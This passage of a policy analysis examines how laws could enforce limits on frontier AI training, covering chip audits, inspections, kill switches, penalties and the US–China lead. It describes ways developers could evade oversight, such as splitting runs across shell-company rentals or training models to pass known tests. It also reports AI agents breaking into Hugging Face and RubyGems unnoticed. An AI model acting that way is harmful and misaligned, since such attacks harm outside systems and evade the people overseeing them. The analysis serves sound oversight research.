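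The draft does not make buying chips conditional on good behaviour. Belfield would add this condition, so that a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips to build a frontier model.

### Notice before training

The British draft doesn't require developers to announce a training run. Belfield would start with a duty to notify the government, then add a risk assessment, and eventually require approval, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A duty to notify is useful even if officials can't block the run, because inspectors would know when to visit. It is also easy to enforce, since a prosecutor would only have to prove that the run was large and that the company didn't report it.

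Auditors could look for unannounced training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, an idea Belfield takes from the researcher Yonadav Shavit. A chip that answers late is probably busy with something else. Suppose companies report 100,000 chips as idle, and one company is secretly training on 10,000 of them. Each challenge has a 10% chance of reaching a busy chip, so 30 challenges would reach at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30).

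That works only for chips the auditor knows about and the company has reported as idle. The challenge doesn't show what a busy chip is doing, so a company could still pass off training as ordinary service to customers, and an inspector would have to visit the site to check.

### Inspecting the model

Clause 25 would let the home secretary send inspectors into business premises without a court warrant. They could examine equipment and records, copy data, demand explanations, and require the company to let them test any AI system. They could inspect a regulated supplier without suspecting wrongdoing. The draft is less clear about whether they could do the same to a developer, because it refers to "monitoring obligations" in a clause that mainly sets precautions. If officials reasonably suspected one of the main offences, they could inspect anyone.

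Inspectors could also bar the company from watching the tests or keeping the details, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them.

AISI currently tests models only with permission, which a foreign government can take away. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from some frontier models, and that AISI resumed its work only in the autumn of 2026. Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*). The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 would entitle officials to the model weights. Testers could then work without relying on the company's equipment, but the government would have to protect another copy of the weights from theft.

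### Employees who report a violation

Inspectors on short visits may miss problems that a company's engineers already know about. Clause 24 would require secure, anonymous channels for reporting to law enforcement, immunity for people who report in good faith after taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach, and criminal penalties for retaliation.

The drafting needs work. The immunity covers prosecution "under this Part", which contains offences such as obstructing an inspector. The superintelligence offences are in a different part, so an engineer who reported her own team's illegal project might have no immunity for having worked on it. The ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, but ministers would have six months to set up the protections.

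### Stopping the run

If the inspectors found a problem, the home secretary could choose between two orders. A suspension notice would require a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction wouldn't require wrongdoing, only that a listed skill, such as cyberattack, has reached or is approaching a level that threatens national security, and that the order is necessary to deal with the risk.

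The draft limits the emergency direction to six months at a time but sets no maximum for a suspension notice. It provides no right of appeal against either, so a company would have to ask the High Court for judicial review. The home secretary could also order the company to preserve data and equipment, which would stop it from deleting evidence.

Both orders depend on the company obeying. The draft gives officials no express power to switch off the machines directly, which they might need if the staff refused or a model was already attacking outside systems.

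Under the draft, a developer would need permission to release a finished model only if it was a superintelligence. To hold back any other dangerous model, officials would have to use one of the two orders before the release date. S. 2938 instead bars release until the developer is cooperating with the testing programme.

### The kill switch

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life.

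Data centres used for AI would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. The regulations could also have let officials close the premises of an operator that broke these rules and turn off its systems. The operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown.

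Eleven other MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, sponsored the amendment. The Commons debated it on 16 June (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)) but did not add it to the bill. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tried again in the Lords in September.

The UK government rejected the proposed kill switch on 11 September because "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). It also argued that people abroad could still build or misuse the models. That doesn't address the case the amendment was written for, because switching off a data centre in London would stop whatever is running there.

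A better objection is that a shutdown could do more harm than the incident. Large organisations run thousands of models and services on shared infrastructure, as an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot points out in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Sobel's version partly allowed for this, because the minister could have shut down one AI system instead of the whole building. The executive also argues that no shutdown power would have prevented the incidents of 2026. A switch is meant to stop an attack that has already started, but it is useless until someone notices the attack, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its own.

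The amendment was also limited to emergencies involving an AI system available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain. If an unreleased prototype had broken into British hospitals, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the minister would probably have had no power to act.

A week before the rejection, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In October the government added its own AI clause to the cyber bill. Two critics disagree about how far the clause goes, though neither describes a power to stop a training run. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect developers anywhere, require tests and impose sanctions if a British energy company or data centre relies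 on their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does too little, because it lets the government gather information after an incident but leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary.

### What breaking the rules would cost

| Law or proposal | Penalty for individuals | Penalty for companies |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's draft, main offences | Up to life in prison | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
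| ControlAI's draft, disobeying an inspector, suspension notice or emergency direction | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | A fine |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Up to 20 years in prison | Dissolution |
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

A company that defied S. 2938 for a year would owe at least $365 million. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to end that year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. The minimum fine would be about 1.8% of $20 billion, and a smaller share of today's revenue if OpenAI has kept growing. It would be less than 0.5% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public. But for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the state laws, it would be 73% of that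 revenue. A flat fine therefore deters small companies far more than the leaders, although a court could impose more than the bill's minimum.

With turnover of $20 billion a year, OpenAI would earn enough to pay New York's $1 million penalty in about 26 minutes. A fine of 10% of turnover would be $2 billion. Under the British draft, a court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued, or about $2.7 million a day for OpenAI. On conviction, the court would also have to confiscate the weights, training data and hardware involved, and normally order their destruction. Losing these might hurt a company that has spent billions on a model more than the fine would.

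Unlike a fine, a prison sentence can't be passed on from an executive to shareholders. However, criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have found that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, but executives who don't expect to be caught also have little reason to fear a long sentence.

Another American proposal would punish companies for the harm their AI causes, rather than for breaching a precondition. The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced by Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy in October 2026, could make companies that build or run AI agents liable when those agents hack something, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). One large provider's contracts already make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can shift the cost of a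 lawsuit to customers, but they cannot transfer a prison sentence.

### Training spread over many sites

The developer could rent 500 chips from each of 20 suppliers instead of 10,000 from one. Its share of each supplier's capacity might then be too small to appear in the regular returns. The full registers would still list it, but officials would have to request all 20 and add up the figures. If the developer rented through several shell companies, officials might not realize that the rentals were connected.

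The usual remedy is to make suppliers check who ultimately controls each customer, as banks do, and to add up the computing a developer uses across all its sites. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in 2024. Large suppliers can carry out such checks, but small ones may lack the staff and have little reason to try.

Training across distant sites is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging updates. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, some 1,700 times fewer than the imaginary run. Methods have since had two years to improve, and Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for his scheme. For now, a company hiding a frontier run would also have to hide its electricity bills and keep its engineers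 from revealing the run.

### Improvement after training

A developer can obey every rule during training and then make the model more dangerous with better tools or more computing time. The remedy is to test the model again after any important change and at regular intervals. Clause 25 would allow this, since inspectors could demand access to finished systems as well as those in training.

Repeated testing need not cost much, since the models that beat AISI's Zero Energy network typically did so for a few hundred dollars a run. But AISI took months to build that network, so officials are more likely to run out of difficult tests than money. They would also need to know when a developer had changed something, which outsiders often can't see.

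### Internal use

In May 2026, the software registry RubyGems suspended new sign-ups after an attack involving hundreds of malicious packages. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", and that OpenAI said it was investigating. Outsiders had to infer the source from evidence left by the attack because they couldn't see what was happening inside the company.

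The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could see such work as it happened, and there is plenty of precedent for them. American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at power stations since the late 1970s, and limit how long each stays so that they don't become too close to the staff. An AI regulator would need far fewer inspectors because there are only a handful of frontier developers, but they would have to understand the work and read the models' logs.

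However, evaluators embedded in a company could find problems and still fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had identified many of the problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. To avoid this, an embedded evaluator would need to report directly to someone who could stop the work, and that person would have to respond by a deadline.

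### Weights that nobody can recall

A court can order a developer to destroy its own copies of a model, but it can't find every copy on other people's computers. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone leaked them within about a week. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people kept sharing them. S. 2938 counts publishing weights as deployment, but its daily fine is meant to make a company stop a violation, and a company can't take back weights that others have already downloaded.

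Regulators therefore have to enforce the rules before a company publishes a model. They could require the company to get permission, and first have testers try to remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, as anyone who downloaded it could. They would also need to check the company's security, because a thief could retrain the model in the same way. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals.

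A second remedy is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, and the British draft would make developers filter their training data for this purpose. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models resisted extensive retraining meant to restore the knowledge, but could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering also works less well for hacking, because a model that is good at writing software has already learned much of what hacking requires.

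### Projects run by the state

Governments have their own reasons to want powerful AI, and they often exempt themselves from the rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

ControlAI tried to prevent this by stating that the ban and the controls on precursors bind the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces. But the part of the draft on inspections, suspension notices and penalties has no such clause, and British courts presume that a law doesn't bind the Crown unless that is stated or clearly implied. A secret military project could therefore be illegal without anyone having a clear power to inspect it. Even if inspectors had that power, the home secretary would have to authorise them to investigate a colleague's department, or work the intelligence services do on the home secretary's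 behalf.

Parliament could make the enforcement powers apply to the Crown and give them to someone outside the government. Britain has a similar arrangement for surveillance, in which a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees the intelligence agencies and can inspect secret work. That arrangement is workable but not foolproof, since a tribunal found in 2023 that MI5 had held people's data unlawfully for years before telling the commissioner about the problem in 2019.

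## Whether one country's rules reduce the risk

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so most countries' parliaments can prohibit very little of that development. How much a national law can achieve depends on whether the country hosts developers, hosts the chips they use, or only buys finished models, and on how other countries respond.

### What a national law can reach

The United States and China can stop a training run directly, because the companies, their engineers and most of their machines are in those two countries. The United States can also restrict AI development abroad through export controls, because American firms design the most advanced AI chips. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that on 15 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from accessing those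 chips through data centres in other countries.

Countries that host data centres have some control over foreign firms' access to computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that Chinese firms rented foreign computing power equal to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, out of a Chinese total of 4.6 million. IFP expected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The host governments could therefore together cut off about a fifth of China's computing power now, and nearly a third by then. But if only one of them refused, its customers could rent in another country.

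A country that buys powerful AI systems but doesn't build them can set conditions on their sale, as the EU does. A foreign developer that dislikes the conditions can stop selling there and keep building, though it would lose much more by leaving the EU than by leaving Iceland. Customs checks also can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

A country can also lose access to a foreign model because of another government's decision. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone (Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*). The British business secretary fears that compulsory testing would lead to Britain losing access to American models. Britain lost access to Fable 5 without such a law, although passing one might still make another cut-off more likely.

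Britain is more than a market, because it has AI data centres and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Under clause 38 of ControlAI's draft bill, an offence requires that a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps take place in the UK. The clause would treat these cases differently:

- **A London team designs a training run that takes place in Texas.** The draft probably applies, if a court considers the design work a substantial part of the project.
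- **An executive in California directs work in a British data centre.** The draft applies, because it treats someone who directs British work from abroad as acting in Britain.
- **An American company designs and trains a model at home, then sells it to British customers over the internet.** The draft doesn't reach the training. It separately bans deploying a superintelligence, but a court would have to decide whether enough of the deployment happens in Britain when the servers are in Texas.

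The last case is the most common one, and a ban on development can do nothing about it.

### If the work moves abroad

A developer could respond to a British ban by moving the work abroad. Google already has engineers and data centres in the United States, so it could transfer a London project there fairly easily, and the world would be no safer. American developers would find it harder to leave a US ban behind, since few other countries have enough chips and electricity for them, and the US government could block chip exports. Their main objection to a ban is that Chinese rivals would continue the work while they could not.

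Amodei once told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that this argument against American legislation was "absolutely correct". By September 2026 he wanted to slow down anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each company first admit outside evaluators, then that companies in democracies coordinate, and finally that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. But in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei still says that the democracies' lead limits how far they can slow down on their own.

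If American companies were seven months ahead and stopped completely, Chinese companies continuing at full speed would catch up in seven months. If they could manage only half that speed without new American models to learn from, they would need 14 months. A legislator therefore has to know both how big the lead is and how much of China's progress depends on American work.

### How far behind China is

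The gap in computing power between the United States and China is large. The research group Epoch AI, in *Huawei Horinger* (2026), estimated on 6 November that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch estimated the site's electricity use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and its chips from Huawei's sales. The site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and Epoch does not expect the gap to close this decade, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

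The site could still do harm. Its chips can perform up to 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. If a training run achieved a quarter of that speed, it would take about a month to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in U.S. Senate bill S. 2938. China can build models that American legislators consider large enough to regulate, but it can't build or run nearly as many as the United States can.

Limited chip production will probably keep China behind the United States in AI computing power for some years. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much specialised memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. American export policy could narrow the gap much faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could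 produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The gap between the models is much smaller, though estimates of it vary. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated in September that open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, were 4.4 months behind closed ones (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Earlier in the year, the Norwegian researcher Havard Tveit Ihle found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Chinese developers may be training their models, perhaps unwittingly, to do well on the published questions.

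Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch, which compares release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on 3 December, adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. The lag may also have been growing by then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases because it has fewer chips to rent, and that the lag could reach nine months.

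All these figures show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that how long Chinese developers would take to reach today's American level is a different question, and a harder one because it requires a forecast. Legislators need that forecast because it determines how long a pause could last.

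### The dispute over copying

The forecast depends heavily on distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

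IFP estimated that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It also estimated that distillation lets the Chinese labs recover about half of that lead. ChinaTalk thinks American work helps China somewhat more than this, because Chinese labs can also buy training materials cheaply a few months later and copy methods that others have already shown to work.

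Beijing rejects the American accusations. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the copying is serious but does not fully explain how Chinese labs built such good models. IFP's estimate also rests on scarce evidence, and some of what it attributes to copying may come from Chinese engineers getting more out of each chip. But ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, shares the view that copying has limits. He banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly telling staff that distillation could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake them (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*).

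### What an American slowdown would cost

If Chinese developers rely on American models, an American law that delayed releases by six months would also delay the models they learn from, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without an agreement with China.

Limits on research would shorten the American lead more, though perhaps less than people expect. IFP estimates that 16 times the computing power gives a lead of 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and American labs that gave up half their computing power would eventually lose about three months of their lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. The American lab could therefore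 match the Chinese lab's research speed with less than 30% of its chips and use the rest for safety work and serving customers.

Parrack says this could go wrong if China pooled its chips in one project or if export controls failed. The lead would also be worth little if spies could steal the model weights, but he argues that slowing down would give companies time to prevent that.

A rule that only delays releases would reduce a country's lead the least, but it does little about the dangers of training and internal use. A law that restricted training and internal use would reduce the lead more.

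Qian doubts that any lead will seem big enough for the United States to slow down. She asked people in Washington how big it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If politicians never name a figure, they can use "get ahead first" to postpone regulation indefinitely.

A British pause on training powerful AI systems would give the world very little extra time unless the United States joined in, because British developers' main rivals are in California and are at least as advanced.

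### Where agreement between governments stands

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this.

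Nothing made public requires Congress or any other legislature to act. The incident channel could be useful, but the American government can pass on only what companies tell it, and no federal AI law requires companies to report incidents.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails, each of which would leave a legislature a lot to decide:

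| Guardrail | What a law would still have to settle |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | How reliable that control must be, and who may stop a system |
| Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents | Which incidents count, and the deadline |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Whether experts have a legal right of access, including to foreign companies' models |
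| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it | What counts as good, and whether benefits can excuse a risk |

No guardrail requires a developer to hold back a system that fails. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this month, and those may be more specific.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups drew up principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The precedent is only partly encouraging. The new international rules did make banks hold more capital, but the United States, the EU and Britain all missed the January 2023 deadline for implementing the final part. G20 declarations are political promises, and in Britain even a binding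 treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament legislates.

The Compact would need American and Chinese support, and few people know what form it will take (Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*). One person familiar with the British discussions suggested building a "coalition of the willing". In September, 22 countries made a start on one by adopting a declaration by Finland and Norway that called for human control of frontier AI and proposed a global system of oversight. Britain did not join, and its government worries that signing formal agreements now could alienate the White House (Mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026)).

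G20 ministers have also endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles, under which countries should avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI and consider the downsides of delaying new products, Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports. This is close to the opposite of what the Commons committee wants. The principles are not binding, so Parliament could still create a regulator, but opponents could quote them.

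### Making a law depend on other countries

A legislature that fears acting alone can pass a law now and have part of it start only when named countries adopt similar rules. Other governments then know what they would get in return for acting. The risk is that the condition is never met. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because it can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. In 2007 the EU offered to raise its 2020 target for cutting emissions from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable promises, but it never adopted the higher target.

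A trigger can also lift a limit. Congress could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and remove the limit if Chinese models came within, say, three months of American ones. That would give Qian the figure she couldn't find in Washington. But estimates of the lag differ by several months, so the law would have to name the test and the body that runs it, and keep the questions secret. Companies that disliked the limit would have an interest in making their Chinese rivals look close.

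If nobody can define the condition well enough, legislators can instead set a date to review the law and look at what other countries have done by then. They would have to decide whether the law lapses or continues if the review reaches no conclusion, because opponents would have a reason to stall the review if the law lapsed by default.

ControlAI's draft combines an immediate ban with a duty to negotiate. The home secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, convene at least one ministerial meeting every six months, and report to Parliament each year, with the first report setting out Britain's negotiating aims. A court could easily check whether the meetings had taken place, but not whether the home secretary had tried hard. The draft also requires talks with the "Five Eyes", Britain's intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and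 New Zealand, but leaves other countries to the home secretary's judgement, who could therefore comply for years without talking to China.

Belfield's proposal would give countries a stronger reason to join. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The countries that make the chips would have to agree first, so Britain could propose the scheme but couldn't start it alone.

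Some rules don't need to be conditional on what other countries do. A requirement to isolate dangerous tests from the internet protects people from tests in British data centres even if no other country adopts it. The case for a condition is stronger for limits on training, because their value depends much more on what rivals do.

### Finding out whether acting first helps

Restrictions that began in the autumn of 2026 could show how much Chinese developers depend on American work. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and the Commerce Department has tightened the rules on renting chips. If Chinese models' lag on secret tests grows from about seven months towards 13 over the next year, an American slowdown would probably slow China too. If the lag stays near seven months, American companies have less room to slow down.

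The two restrictions came at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers could compare companies that rent chips abroad with those that mostly use Huawei's. If both groups fell behind equally, the loss of American outputs would be the likelier cause.

Officials can more easily observe whether rules drive work abroad. Before a law takes effect, they could record where each developer's research staff work and where it does its large training runs, then check again a year later. They should count projects as well as offices, since a company can keep its London office open while starting all its new projects in California.

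The hardest question to answer is whether other countries would follow. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law within a year, but they are not California's rivals. China's response to Amodei's proposal was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to "curb" Chinese AI. An American law that restricted American companies first would test whether Beijing objects to slowing down at all or only to being told to slow down.
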